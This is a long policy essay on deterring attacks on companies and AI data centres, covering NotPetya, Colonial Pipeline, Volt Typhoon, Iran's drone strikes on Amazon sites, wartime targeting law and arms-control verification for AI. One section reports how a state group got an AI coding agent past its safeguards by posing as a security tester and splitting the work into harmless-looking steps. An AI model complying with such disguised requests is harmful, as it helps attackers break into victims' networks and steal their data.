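On 27 June 2017, Russian military intelligence spread malicious software known as NotPetya through updates to M.E.Doc, a tax program widely used by businesses in Ukraine. NotPetya looked like ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays, but the files were unrecoverable. It soon reached multinational companies with offices in Ukraine. The shipping company Maersk put its losses at up to $300 million, and the White House estimated the worldwide total at $10 billion.

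Britain and the United States publicly blamed the Russian military for the NotPetya cyberattack in February 2018. The US Treasury announced sanctions the next month, and in October 2020 American prosecutors charged six Russian officers. None of this compensated the victims, who had to turn to their insurers.

The American drug company Merck claimed $1.4 billion under its all-risk property insurance. Several insurers refused to pay, citing an exclusion for losses from "hostile or warlike action" by a government or its agents. A New Jersey court ruled for Merck in December 2021, and an appeals court agreed in May 2023. The judges held that the exclusion applied to military action in the ordinary sense, not to an attack on accounting software used by civilian companies, even if a government was behind it. Merck and the remaining insurers settled in January 2024, shortly before the state's supreme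 court was to hear the case.

From March 2023, Lloyd's of London required its insurers to exclude losses from state-backed cyberattacks that significantly impair a state's security or ability to function. Policies also had to state how the parties would decide whether a state was responsible for an attack.

The case shows that private victims and their insurers can end up paying for a conflict between states. A government that declares a foreign military responsible for a serious attack strengthens its case for retaliation, but it may also help insurers refuse claims from the companies it wants to protect. An AI developer would face the same uncertainty about coverage after sabotage. The Lloyd's exclusion might not apply to damage to one laboratory, but it might apply to an attack that crippled national security work.

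### Colonial Pipeline pays a ransom

Colonial Pipeline carries about 45% of the fuel used on the American East Coast. On 7 May 2021 a criminal group called DarkSide, which probably operated from Russia, locked the company's business computers with ransomware. The hackers had got in through an old remote-access account that needed only a password. Colonial shut down the pipeline as a precaution, and drivers across the south-east bought petrol until many stations ran out.

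Joseph Blount, Colonial's chief executive, decided to pay 75 bitcoin, then worth about $4.4 million, although the FBI advises victims against paying. He later told Congress that he had put the country's interests first. The decryption tool Colonial got in return was slow, and the company also used its own backups. It restarted the pipeline on 12 May. In June the Justice Department recovered 63.7 of the bitcoin, by then worth about $2.3 million.

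President Biden said there was no evidence that the Russian government had ordered the attack, but that it had some responsibility to deal with criminals on its territory. On 16 June, he met Vladimir Putin in Geneva and gave him a list of 16 kinds of infrastructure that should be off limits. Meanwhile, American regulators issued their first mandatory cybersecurity rules for pipelines.

Colonial Pipeline's chief executive decided whether to yield to a threat that affected the fuel supply of tens of millions of people. Such coercion can succeed even when the government would have refused. Sony similarly made its own decision to cancel the planned release of The Interview, which Obama publicly criticised afterwards. To convince attackers that they will never be paid, a government has to commit its companies as well as itself to refusing, but a company losing money every hour has strong reasons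 to settle. A developer would face the same pressure if an attacker threatened to publish a frontier model's weights. Paying would also be riskier than it was for Colonial, because the attacker could keep a copy.

### Volt Typhoon prepares

In May 2023 Microsoft and the security agencies of the United States and four allies reported that a Chinese state group, which Microsoft calls Volt Typhoon, had broken into American infrastructure networks, including some in Guam, where the United States has important military bases. The group mostly used the networks' own administrative tools, which made it hard to notice. In February 2024 American agencies said that it had been in some networks for at least five years. Its targets included energy, water, transport and communications companies, many of which had little worth spying on. The agencies concluded that it was preparing to disrupt them in a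 crisis or war.

China denied involvement. The FBI had already used a court order to remove the group's software from hundreds of American routers, mostly in homes and small offices, which the hackers were using to hide their traffic. Officials also published technical advice and urged companies to search their networks. Nobody demanded a ransom, and there is no reliable total for the cost of finding and removing the hackers.

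American threats of retaliation may have helped to deter China from turning off the power, but they did not stop it from preparing to. Even the deterrent effect is hard to confirm, because China would look the same from outside if it were simply waiting for a war over Taiwan. The norm against damaging civilian infrastructure doesn't clearly cover such preparation, since a hacker who has only gained access has not damaged anything yet. Discussing earlier reports of Russian and Chinese software in the American grid, Nye had raised the possibility that the intruders wanted their victims to find it, as a warning. In that case the preparation was itself meant as a deterrent.

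Cyber deterrence is a discouraging precedent for deterring states from preparing to steal or sabotage AI models. A threat to retaliate for damage gives a rival little reason to leave a network it has quietly entered. Forcing the rival to leave is compellence rather than deterrence, and the defender must first find the intruder on equipment that somebody else owns.

### What companies do for themselves

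Companies have taken on some of the work of identifying attackers, which deterrence theory gives to states. In February 2013 the American security firm Mandiant publicly linked years of commercial hacking to a Chinese army unit in Shanghai, more than a year before the indictments of Chinese officers. Nye thought private attribution was useful because it let governments make a case without revealing their sources. It can also be wrong. Many people blamed Russia for a large theft of customer data from the bank JPMorgan Chase, until American prosecutors identified a criminal gang led by two Israelis and an American. eSecurity Planet's *President Trump Signs Memo Expanding Private Sector Role in Offensive Cyber Operations* quotes Nick Carr of Microsoft, who worries that people are "regularly and willingly wrong" about important incidents.

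Companies also take down attackers' servers. Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit usually asks a court for permission to seize the internet addresses that criminals use to control infected computers. In October 2020 it did this to TrickBot, a network of infected computers, around the time Cyber Command was carrying out its own operation against the same network. Google recently set up a disruption unit too, according to *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime* from CSIS, a Washington research institute.

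In April 2018, after the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks, 34 companies including Microsoft and Facebook signed the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, pledging to protect customers everywhere and not to help any government launch cyberattacks. Apple, Amazon and Google did not sign at the launch. The pledge has no inspectors or penalties, so a company that breaks it mainly risks its reputation. It is still unusual because the signatories promised to withhold help from their own governments as well as foreign ones.

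Members of the Cybersecurity Tech Accord also oppose "hack back", which the group's *No Hacking Back* (2020) defines as offensive action that a company takes, independently of governments, to recover stolen data or harm an attacker's systems. In a more recent statement, the group argues that hacking back requires people to keep software flaws secret instead of fixing them, that companies will sometimes hit the wrong target, and that AI leaves less time for human judgement and diplomacy. Supporters answer that some companies have better information and more capacity than the police, and that criminals face too few consequences. Bills to legalise limited forms of hacking back have failed in Congress, and federal law forbids breaking into a computer without authorisation, even to recover one's own files.

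American policy has moved towards using companies without letting them act alone. The national cyber strategy of March 2026 promised to "unleash the private sector" against adversaries' networks. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said soon afterwards that he did not mean companies conducting offensive campaigns. But *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), a presidential memorandum signed on 12 August, set up a programme that lets vetted American firms, working as government contractors, spy on foreign criminal groups and disrupt or destroy their systems. Officials from the Justice Department and the Department of Homeland Security must approve every operation in writing. They cannot approve one likely to kill or seriously injure anyone, or to amount to a use of force under international law. A firm may also have to post a bond of at least $1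 million, which it would lose if it broke its contract.

A company still has no general right to retaliate on its own. It can propose an operation, including one based on information from its customers, but the government decides whether it goes ahead. This reduces the danger of vigilante attacks, but it also makes the United States more clearly accountable for what its contractors do.

The programme excludes state hackers, but less completely than CSIS suggests when it writes that the memorandum forbids operations against "state-associated groups". The text rules out only groups that belong to a foreign government or operate wholly under its direction, and officials are to assume that a group does neither unless "clear intelligence" shows otherwise. A gang that works part-time for Russian intelligence could therefore be a legitimate target. In Defense One's *The Russian hurdle in Trump’s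 new offensive cyber program* (2026), the former White House official Michael Daniel says this could force Moscow either to admit its ties to the gang or to let the gang take the damage. But he warns that accidentally hitting Russian intelligence officers would have much greater consequences.

Participating firms might become targets. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* that by mid-October the administration had still not settled how it would pay or protect them. CSIS recommends temporary legal immunity and plans to protect employees from organised crime. Nuclear strategists rarely had to consider whether a contractor's staff would need protection from retaliation by the other side.

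### Attackers start using commercial AI

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude Code tool to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The hackers presented the work to Claude as defensive testing for a security firm and split it into steps that looked harmless on their own. Claude then searched networks, wrote code to exploit their flaws and sorted stolen data. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in for a handful of decisions in each attack. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded, and Claude sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as secret.

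Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September, closed the accounts, warned the victims and passed information to the authorities. It had supplied the tool, and it also investigated the campaign and made the public accusation, which China denied. Its records of what the hackers asked Claude to do gave it evidence that an intelligence agency might never have obtained. But because the evidence was in the company's own records, the accusation was hard to check, and some outside researchers complained that Anthropic had published too few technical details.

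Anthropic could stop these users because they were sending requests to its servers. By late 2026 many attackers had found ways around that kind of control. On 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks using AI agents (CyberScoop, "UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks", November 2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure worldwide since at least October (Newsweek, "FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks", December 2026).

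The British agency thought the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not new in kind, and that good security practice would prevent nearly all of them. That favours deterrence by denial over punishment, which becomes harder as more people can mount a competent attack, because there are more suspects and most of them can't be warned through diplomatic channels. The Stimson Center's *Beyond Denial* argues that governments should also hold attackers to account, which is reasonable where a state is responsible and others can show it, but would do less to deter an unidentified person running an open model on a rented server.

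Denial also depends on companies sharing what they have seen with one another and the government. A 2015 US law protects them from lawsuits when they do so, but Congress has kept it in force through temporary extensions, the latest of which was due to expire in December 2026. In November, 35 industry groups asked Congress to renew it (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Companies warn cyber threat sharing could suffer without new legal protections*). They wanted another ten years and cited the threat from AI (Geller, 2026, *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*).

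### Why a frontier model is a different kind of asset

For AI developers, denial means keeping intruders away from model weights and cutting off customers who misuse a model. Denial matters more for them than for a pipeline operator. Colonial Pipeline restored service within a week and recovered most of its bitcoin, but a developer could not get stolen weights back by punishing the thief. Attribution would again be a joint task, because the company would hold the access records and the government would hold the intelligence. Each would have reasons to withhold some of its evidence.

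The thresholds for retaliation against cyber operations fit AI badly. Nye distinguishes copying information from disrupting or destroying it, and notes that states generally treat an operation as an armed attack only if it destroys property or hurts people. Copying the weights of the world's best model does neither, so by this standard it would be less serious than wiping a film studio's computers, though it could change the balance of power far more. A government that would regard such a theft as grave has to say so beforehand, because its rivals cannot infer this from how it has treated past espionage.

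AI differs most from these cyber cases in the attacker's motive. Nobody attacked Sony, Merck or Colonial because they feared what the company might be able to do next year, and nobody felt less safe when these companies improved their security. A frontier model can be stolen or sabotaged, but one like Claude Mythos Preview can also find the flaws that let its owner's government into other countries' networks. A rival state may therefore see better protection for an AI laboratory as a threat. It also has less reason to respect a norm against attacking company networks. That norm covers civilian services that do other states no harm, and a state that fears a laboratory's next model will not see the laboratory as harmless.

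## Can company data centres be attacked, and who protects them?

Hackers can copy a company's files or lock its computers from abroad, and governments have mostly treated such attacks as less than war. In March 2026 Iran sent drones against commercial data centres in the Gulf. *Clouds of war* (2026), published by the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), calls this the first documented case of a military operation deliberately targeting data centres. They belonged to Amazon and stood in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, although Iran's main enemies were the United States and Israel. Nuclear strategists, by contrast, assumed that an attack on a weapon was an attack on the state that owned it.

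### Iran's strikes on Amazon

The United States and Israel began attacking Iran on 28 February. On 1 March, Iranian Shahed drones hit two data centres in the UAE run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. Another drone struck near a third AWS site, in Bahrain, and damaged it too. According to company statements quoted in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026), the strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and water used for firefighting caused further damage.

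Cloud companies divide each region into "availability zones" so that one can take over if another fails. *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes* (Abuwasel, 2026) reports that the strikes crippled two of the three zones in the UAE at once and one in Bahrain, so the usual backups did not work. Three large Emirati banks and the ride-hailing company Careem reported outages. Some affected companies did little business in the Middle East and had not known that their work ran through it.

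AWS confirmed another disruption in Bahrain after drone attacks on 24 March, according to Arab News' *Amazon's cloud arm says Bahrain service disrupted after drone attacks* (2026). Iran reportedly hit Amazon there again on 1 April, and Iranian state media claimed an attack on an Oracle data centre in Dubai the next day, according to NDTV. AWS's entire Bahrain region went offline that month. On 21 July Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had destroyed Amazon's main site in Bahrain with cruise missiles, but TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) found no independent confirmation. On 15 September AWS announced that it could not recover anything stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones, though most customers had already moved their work elsewhere.

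*Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports that, according to Iran's Fars News Agency, the attacks were meant to find out how such centres supported the enemy's military and intelligence work. Iranian media also pointed out that the American military used Claude, which runs on AWS. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the British defence institute RUSI, finds it highly likely that Iran hit the UAE sites on purpose but highly unlikely that it knew whether any army used them. The strikes could still damage the Gulf's reputation as a safe place to invest, disrupt daily life and warn anyone who supported American forces.

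Nobody has publicly established whether an army used the Amazon data centres that Iran attacked. When DefenseScoop asked for *Commercial data centers emerge as targets in modern warfare*, an Amazon spokesperson did not answer directly and the Pentagon did not immediately reply. Pentagon rules generally require cloud contractors to keep Pentagon data in the United States or on Pentagon premises. But Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* notes that armies like to run AI close to the fighting, where delays matter, so running a model in the Gulf would be more plausible than storing files there.

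Iran's data centres came under attack too. Moffet and Travers (2026) report in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* that American and Israeli forces bombed at least two in Tehran on 5 March, and describe the bombing as a response to the strikes on Amazon. On 11 March a missile hit a data centre of Bank Sepah, the state bank that pays much of Iran's military, reportedly while it was processing their salaries. NDTV reports that the missile was apparently American or Israeli.

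The same day, an outlet linked to the Revolutionary Guards listed 29 more technology sites as targets. On 31 March the Guards threatened 18 companies by name and told their staff to leave work. An anonymous White House official replied that the US military was ready to "curtail any attacks by Iran", according to Polskie Radio's *White House says U.S. military ready to counter Iran after threat* (2026). The official promised defence but did not threaten to retaliate on the companies' behalf. After the 1 April attack, Bahrain's interior ministry confirmed a fire at a company's site without naming the company, according to Pattanaik's *Amazon's Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say* (2026). Amazon advised its customers to move their work to other regions.

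### What makes a data centre a lawful target

The law of armed conflict binds both sides equally, whoever started the war. Armed forces may attack military objectives but not civilian objects, and every object is one or the other.

An object must pass two tests to count as a military objective. By its nature, location, purpose or use, it must "make an effective contribution to military action". Destroying, capturing or neutralising it must also offer "a definite military advantage" in the circumstances at the time. According to Just Security, a data centre passes the first test fairly easily, for example by storing military intelligence or running an army's AI. The second test is stricter, because a hypothetical advantage isn't enough. Bank Sepah is debatable under both tests, since soldiers need their pay but late wages may not affect any operation.

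When in doubt, commanders must presume an object is civilian unless their information indicates otherwise. They may not bomb a building to find out what is inside, which is roughly what Iranian media said the Guards had done. Just Security does not reach a final verdict on the Gulf strikes because too many facts are missing, but Moffet and Travers call them likely war crimes.

Lawyers disagree about when an attacker may strike a building that serves both armies and civilians. Suppose one holds 1,000 servers, of which 50 run military software. Both main schools accept that the whole building is a military objective. The United States and Israel hold that an attacker need not count damage to the other 950 servers as civilian harm. The International Committee of the Red Cross holds that the attacker must count it, cancel the attack if the civilian harm would be excessive, and use a narrower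 method, such as a cyber operation, if one would work. Both schools count foreseeable deaths from an outage, for instance at a hospital, but not the inconvenience of being locked out of a bank account. Moffet and Travers take a stricter view than either school, arguing that an attack on a shared building may be indiscriminate because a bomb cannot hit only the military servers.

Sources also disagree about whether backups affect the military advantage of an attack. UNIDIR says an attacker must ignore backups when judging that advantage. According to Lieber Institute's *Dual-Purpose Objects* (2026), written by two professors at the US Military Academy, destroying one server might bring no definite advantage if the same information is stored elsewhere. Just Security says the advantage exists but is small, and so justifies less harm to civilians. The answer could decide whether an attack on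 an AI company's data centre is lawful, because the company can keep copies of a model's weights in several countries.

### Three kinds of AI site

If army officers use an AI model running in a commercial data centre to choose targets during a war, the enemy may attack the building, subject to the limits on civilian harm. The enemy gains less from the attack if the army can switch to another site. Keeping a spare copy of the weights is easy, but the army would also need enough spare chips to run it.

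A site that trained a model now in military use is better protected. Just Security says past training is not enough to justify an attack, since the attacker must expect to affect present or future operations. The finished weights are now stored elsewhere, so bombing the site would not take them away from the army. But the site may still be training updates for military customers. The Pentagon depended on Anthropic for each new version of Claude, so an enemy could argue that a site training the next version was already contributing to the war. The argument is weaker if the company is training a general model that the army may or may not buy.

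The hard case is a site that has no military customer but is training a commercial model that a rival fears. To justify an attack, the rival would have to rely on the site's "purpose", meaning its expected future use. On Just Security's reading, military use has to be almost certain, and a contract between a company and an army is not conclusive. The Lieber Institute article accepts weaker evidence: a contract for military use can be enough to show what the enemy intends, and exceptionally powerful computers may qualify because an army could use them for battlefield simulations. The article warns against presuming that any data centre is a target, but on its reading most frontier sites would be at some risk in a long war.

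Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) depends on threats to attack this third kind of site before anyone knows what the finished model can do. At that stage, it is hard to show that an attack would bring a definite military advantage. The legal case for an attack is much stronger once an army adopts the model, but by then it is too late to stop the model from being built.

### The law in peacetime

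A government trying to stop an AI race would probably want to act before any war began, when the wartime rules on choosing targets do not yet apply. The UN Charter still forbids states from threatening or using force against one another. Its main exceptions are action authorised by the Security Council and self-defence if an armed attack occurs. Some governments claim a right to strike first when an attack is imminent, but training a model is not an attack.

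The nearest nuclear precedent is Israel's bombing of Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor in June 1981. Israel said it feared that Iraq would use the reactor to make bombs. The UN Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the raid. Israel had a better argument than a state would have for bombing a company that sells software to civilian customers, because Osirak belonged to a government suspected of wanting nuclear weapons.

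The Charter's ban on threats is also a problem for MAIM, because the plan in *Superintelligence Strategy* requires governments to advertise that they are willing to do something that may be illegal. Covert cyber sabotage might not count as force, but it could break other rules whose scope states dispute. Such sabotage may also stop working. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to sabotage, a state would have to rely on threatening missile strikes on data centres, which would risk nuclear escalation.

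States could agree in advance, by treaty, when such attacks are allowed. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty that would permit "Protective Actions" against states developing superintelligence, including narrowly targeted airstrikes if diplomacy failed. The use of force would have to stop once the threat ended. The drafters made these consequences explicit because they think clear consequences deter better. However, a state that refused to sign would not have consented to such actions, and it might be the one the others most wanted to stop.

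A government that feared for its survival might ignore the law. The law would still affect what happened next, because a state whose data centres had been bombed in peacetime could claim self-defence and ask its allies for help. That makes an attack riskier for the attacker and the threat of one less credible.

### Between a missile silo and a city

Nuclear planners distinguish counterforce targeting, aimed at an enemy's weapons, from countervalue targeting, aimed at its cities and economy. In 1962 the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, proposed that in a nuclear war the United States should strike Soviet forces and spare Soviet cities, so that Moscow would have a reason to spare American ones. This fits Schelling's view that the power to hurt works best when held in reserve, because threatening a city can restrain an enemy only while the city is still standing.

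A frontier data centre is partly a military target and partly a civilian one. Destroying it takes away computing power that a rival could use for weapons, but also hurts investors, banks and ordinary customers. The attacker may mean only to disarm the rival, but the rival may see the attack as punishment and respond in kind. The attacker also loses the ability to influence the rival by threatening to destroy the data centre.

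In April Iran threatened to hit Stargate UAE, a planned one-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi whose partners include OpenAI and Nvidia, if the United States attacked Iranian power plants, according to w.media's *Iran directly threatens Stargate UAE* (2026). This was an ordinary deterrent threat, except that the target belonged largely to companies with no say over American bombing. In July American forces hit the unfinished Darkhovin nuclear power plant. Iran said it responded with the unconfirmed missile attack on Amazon's site in Bahrain, which was already out of service.

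Far fewer people work in a data centre than live in a city, so an attacker may expect less outrage and a milder response. Many Cold War strategists welcomed defences around missile silos but worried about defences around cities, because a government that expected to survive retaliation might be tempted to strike first. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 restricted nationwide defences partly for this reason. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, has suggested that data centres in the Middle East may need missile defence, as Kahn reports. The purpose of such defences would be more ambiguous than it was for silos and cities, because a rival could not tell from a missile battery whether the data centre held a bank's records or was being used to develop superintelligence.

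### Would a state fight for a company's property?

Legally, a strike on a data centre is primarily an attack on the country where it stands. Just Security concludes that Iran's bombardment began armed conflicts with the UAE and Bahrain. A data centre in Dubai is not American territory just because an American company owns it. The United States could have helped its Gulf partners defend themselves at their request, but it would have a much stronger claim to have been attacked itself if the data centre were in Virginia.

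Governments can narrow that gap by treating private property as their own. In 1987, during the war between Iran and Iraq, Kuwait registered eleven oil tankers under the American flag so that the US Navy would escort them. The escorts served as a costly signal and a tripwire, but they did not deter every attack. One tanker hit a mine on the first convoy. A missile struck another that October, and American warships retaliated by attacking Iranian oil platforms. In 2003 the International Court of Justice found that the retaliation did not qualify as self-defence. It also observed that an attack on a different tanker, American-owned but flying another country's flag, was not in itself an attack on the United States.

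Commercial satellites came under a similar threat in October 2022, when the Russian diplomat Konstantin Vorontsov told a UN committee that "quasi-civilian" infrastructure helping Ukraine could be a legitimate target for retaliation. Ukraine was using Starlink, as well as images from other companies' satellites. The White House said it would respond to any attack on American infrastructure, without saying how. Over the following year Russia jammed Starlink signals but did not shoot any of the satellites down.

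The American warning may have helped, but Russia had other reasons for restraint. Starlink had thousands of satellites, so losing a few would hardly have affected the war, and the debris could have endangered Russia's own satellites. Neither reason applies to an attack on a large data centre. Russia also hacked a satellite network owned by another American company, Viasat, as its invasion began, and Western governments responded by publicly blaming Moscow. Russia seems to have been willing to interfere with American companies' satellite networks, but not to physically destroy their satellites.

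CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare*, by Emily Harding, proposes a clearer promise that the United States will treat an attack on the assets of critical American companies as an attack on the country. Harding says the government should meet the first test of that promise with "decisive force". She would keep the list of companies vague, to protect many of them without committing the government to fight for each one.

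Such a promise would have added little in March, because American forces were already bombing Iran and had less left to threaten. It might do more in peacetime, when a rival still has something to lose. But the vagueness could be a serious weakness for AI companies. In early March the Pentagon was using Claude in the war while formally declaring Anthropic a supply-chain risk, so a foreign government could reasonably have wondered whether Washington would fight for Anthropic's property.

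### Why companies build within range

The Gulf offers technology companies cheap energy, plentiful investment and nearby customers. Many governments also require certain public data to stay within their borders, so companies that want their business have to build there. Abuwasel notes that contractors often have to store their data locally too. Sensitive government work and ordinary business therefore end up in the same few buildings.

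A company has little hope of making an attacker pay for damage. During the Spanish-American War of 1898, the US Navy cut a British company's telegraph cables in Cuba. The company's agreements with Spain required it to carry official messages, and in 1923 an arbitration tribunal ruled that the United States owed the company nothing. Property insurers often exclude war damage. Abuwasel adds that Dubai courts may make a cloud provider refund its customers, because they once held that an airline charter company should have foreseen disruption from a war already under way. Investors seemed unworried, and Amazon's shares rose about 3% after the first strikes. Analysts expected frightened customers to pay for backup in more regions.

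Harding suggests the government could act as a backup insurer. That would keep companies operating after an attack, but it could also encourage them to build in dangerous places. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company would save $600 million by building a $10 billion data centre in the Gulf instead of at home, but there is an 8% chance that a war will destroy it. The expected loss is $800 million, so the company builds at home. If the government agrees to cover half of any loss, the company's expected loss falls to $400 million and it builds in the Gulf. The public takes on the other $400 million of expected loss, and the government has one more foreign site to defend.

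Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) argues that decisions about building these centres abroad are becoming strategic, and that governments should ask which equipment and work can go to which countries. Governments could start by separating military work from civilian work. The law already requires states to take feasible precautions to protect civilians from the effects of attacks. Amazon makes self-contained data centres that the Pentagon can use separately from other customers. But separation could make it harder for armies to get advanced chips, since they lack these chips themselves and use the commercial cloud partly to get them.

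Moving computing work abroad, as Amazon advised after the strikes, protects data but can spread the conflict. UNIDIR warns that an army's computing may end up in neutral countries, and that an enemy who wants to stop it may feel compelled to strike there. Cloud companies can routinely shift work between continents, and the receiving country's government may not know that it is now hosting military computing.

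## Why is a technology like AI hard to bring under arms control?

Arms control requires each side to check that the other is keeping its promise. A government could hardly prove to a rival that a data centre on its own soil isn't running military software if it doesn't know itself. Inspections are also risky, because an inspector who sees enough to catch cheating may learn where the country is weak.

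### The price of letting inspectors in

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that because weapons are expensive, two rivals would both be better off if they skipped the arms race and agreed at once on whatever settlement it would have led to. The usual explanation for why they rarely do is that each fears the other will cheat in secret, but Coe and Vaynman think this is incomplete, because a state that means to comply can let inspectors in to confirm it.

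One explanation is a trade-off between transparency and security. An arms control agreement needs enough inspection to deter cheating, but too much inspection can reveal so much about a state that its rival would gain more by attacking or building up its own forces than by keeping the agreement. If deterring cheating requires more inspection than the inspected state can safely allow, no agreement will hold.

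A simplified version of their model, with invented numbers, shows how this happens. Suppose a state that secretly arms gains 60 if undetected and loses 40 if its rival finds out. The state benefits from cheating unless the chance of detection is at least 60%, since 0.6 × 40 equals 0.4 × 60. Suppose also that any inspection with more than a 50% chance of detecting cheating would reveal how to get past the state's air defences. The rival needs 60% and the state can allow only 50%, so both build weapons. A less revealing method that raised the safe level to 70% would make an agreement possible. If inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, the two sides could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat, because inspectors could search as thoroughly as needed.

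Iraq shows how arms control can fail when inspections also threaten a leader's security. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors, and American officials concluded that it had weapons to hide. The office responsible for concealing the programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, while the United States was helping his opponents try to overthrow him. Inspectors who searched that office thoroughly would have learned how to reach him, and the CIA had already infiltrated earlier inspection teams.

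Better inspection procedures can sometimes rescue an agreement. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspecting any Soviet missile site at any time, then realised that it didn't want Soviet inspectors in its own factories on the same terms. For the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American negotiators instead proposed close inspection of a single production plant, and devised a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving the plant was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles.

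Deciding how much verification is enough is partly a political judgement. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that in early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to police a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but neither number came from technical measurements. The ban Kennedy accepted that year did not cover underground tests, which were the kind that needed intrusive checks.

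### Distinguishability and integration

Nearly every military technology also has civilian uses, so being dual-use cannot by itself explain why states have limited missiles but not drones. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) distinguishes two properties that determine how severe the trade-off is.

Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use. It depends on what the equipment looks like, whether engineers develop the military and civilian versions the same way, where a state deploys them, and how fast the state could convert one into the other. When the two uses are hard to tell apart, inspectors have to look more closely.

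Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. It tends to rise as the technology becomes cheaper and gains more uses. When integration is high, close inspection reveals more secrets unrelated to the agreement.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Few obstacles to an agreement (long-range missiles from about 1970) | Inspections are risky but seldom needed (warships) |
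| **Hard to distinguish** | Close inspections are needed, and states can tolerate them (nuclear technology) | Close inspections are needed, and states cannot tolerate them (anti-satellite weapons) |

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right corner the "dead zone". To test their theory, they studied 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons since about 1760, including firearms, torpedoes and cyber weapons. Some changed character over time, so there were 29 cases. Sixteen were easy to distinguish but widely used, six were hard to distinguish but had few uses, two presented few obstacles to arms control, and five fell in the dead zone.

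**Long-range missiles** became easier to bring under arms control over time. In 1964 the superpowers discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles, but the Soviet Union used the same rockets and launch sites for its spacecraft as for its missiles. The United States asked to inspect both, and Moscow refused. By the early 1970s both countries were putting missiles in hardened underground silos while space rockets still stood on open launch pads, and the Americans stopped asking for inspections. The first agreement limiting these missiles followed in 1972. Coe and Vaynman credit better spy satellites for the agreement. Vaynman and Volpe give more weight to the change in the rockets, and point to a 1971 American intelligence estimate that told the two kinds apart by their design and launch sites. Both probably helped, because satellites could tell missiles from space rockets only if the two looked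 different.

Civilian and military nuclear technology are hard to tell apart because the same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb. States accepted intrusive inspections anyway, since an inspector at a reactor learns little about the country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967, West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use international inspectors for industrial espionage. But they did not mention any wider military danger, and they saw a benefit in letting Moscow confirm that West Germany was not building a bomb.

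Warships have many uses, and a foreign inspector in a shipyard could learn a lot. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 avoided this problem by not requiring inspections. Spies and newspapers could keep count of battleships because they took years to build and carried heavy guns and armour that merchant ships lacked.

Negotiators tried and failed three times between 1978 and 1989 to agree on limits for anti-satellite weapons. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. The Soviet Union wanted a ban to cover the American space shuttle, which the United States insisted was civilian but could not easily prove harmless. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections thorough enough to settle such questions would create an "unacceptable risk" of disclosing information about other American systems.

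The anti-satellite talks are particularly useful evidence because the same two governments signed a second missile agreement in June 1979, while those talks were getting nowhere. Bad relations alone therefore can't explain the failure. The rest of the study depends more on judgement, since the researchers rated the technologies themselves. For example, they class aircraft as easy to distinguish, but Coe and Vaynman quote interwar officials who saw no clear line between the civilian and military aircraft industries. A finished bomber is much easier to recognise than a factory that could start making bombers. The same distinction applies to AI, where a treaty might cover either the finished model or the means of producing it.

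### Why AI falls in the dead zone

AI is not one of the 24 technologies. Vaynman and Volpe left out components and general aids such as computer chips and electricity, partly because including them would have made the theory seem better supported than it is. Most would have fallen in the dead zone, and the absence of limits on them would have seemed to confirm the theory, even though states had little reason to limit them in the first place. Their conclusion about AI is therefore a prediction from the theory.

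Vaynman and Volpe argue that the signs of what an AI system is for lie deep in its software, so inspectors would need to see how it works. Because so many weapons and products will use AI, what inspectors learned about one system could expose weaknesses in others. They developed the argument in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), where they say that effective checks on a general model would probably require access to its algorithms and training data. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) also describes AI's civilian and military uses as "inseparable", but describes large-scale computing as partly observable.

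In their 2023 article, Vaynman and Volpe suggested that states regulate how others use AI instead of what AI they possess. A rule against using AI to shut down hospitals, for example, would need no inspectors in laboratories, because the victims would notice a violation. They acknowledge that a state could respond only after the damage is done. That may be tolerable for a cyberattack that a hospital can recover from, but such rules offer little protection against a model that escapes its developers' control or gives one country a decisive advantage.

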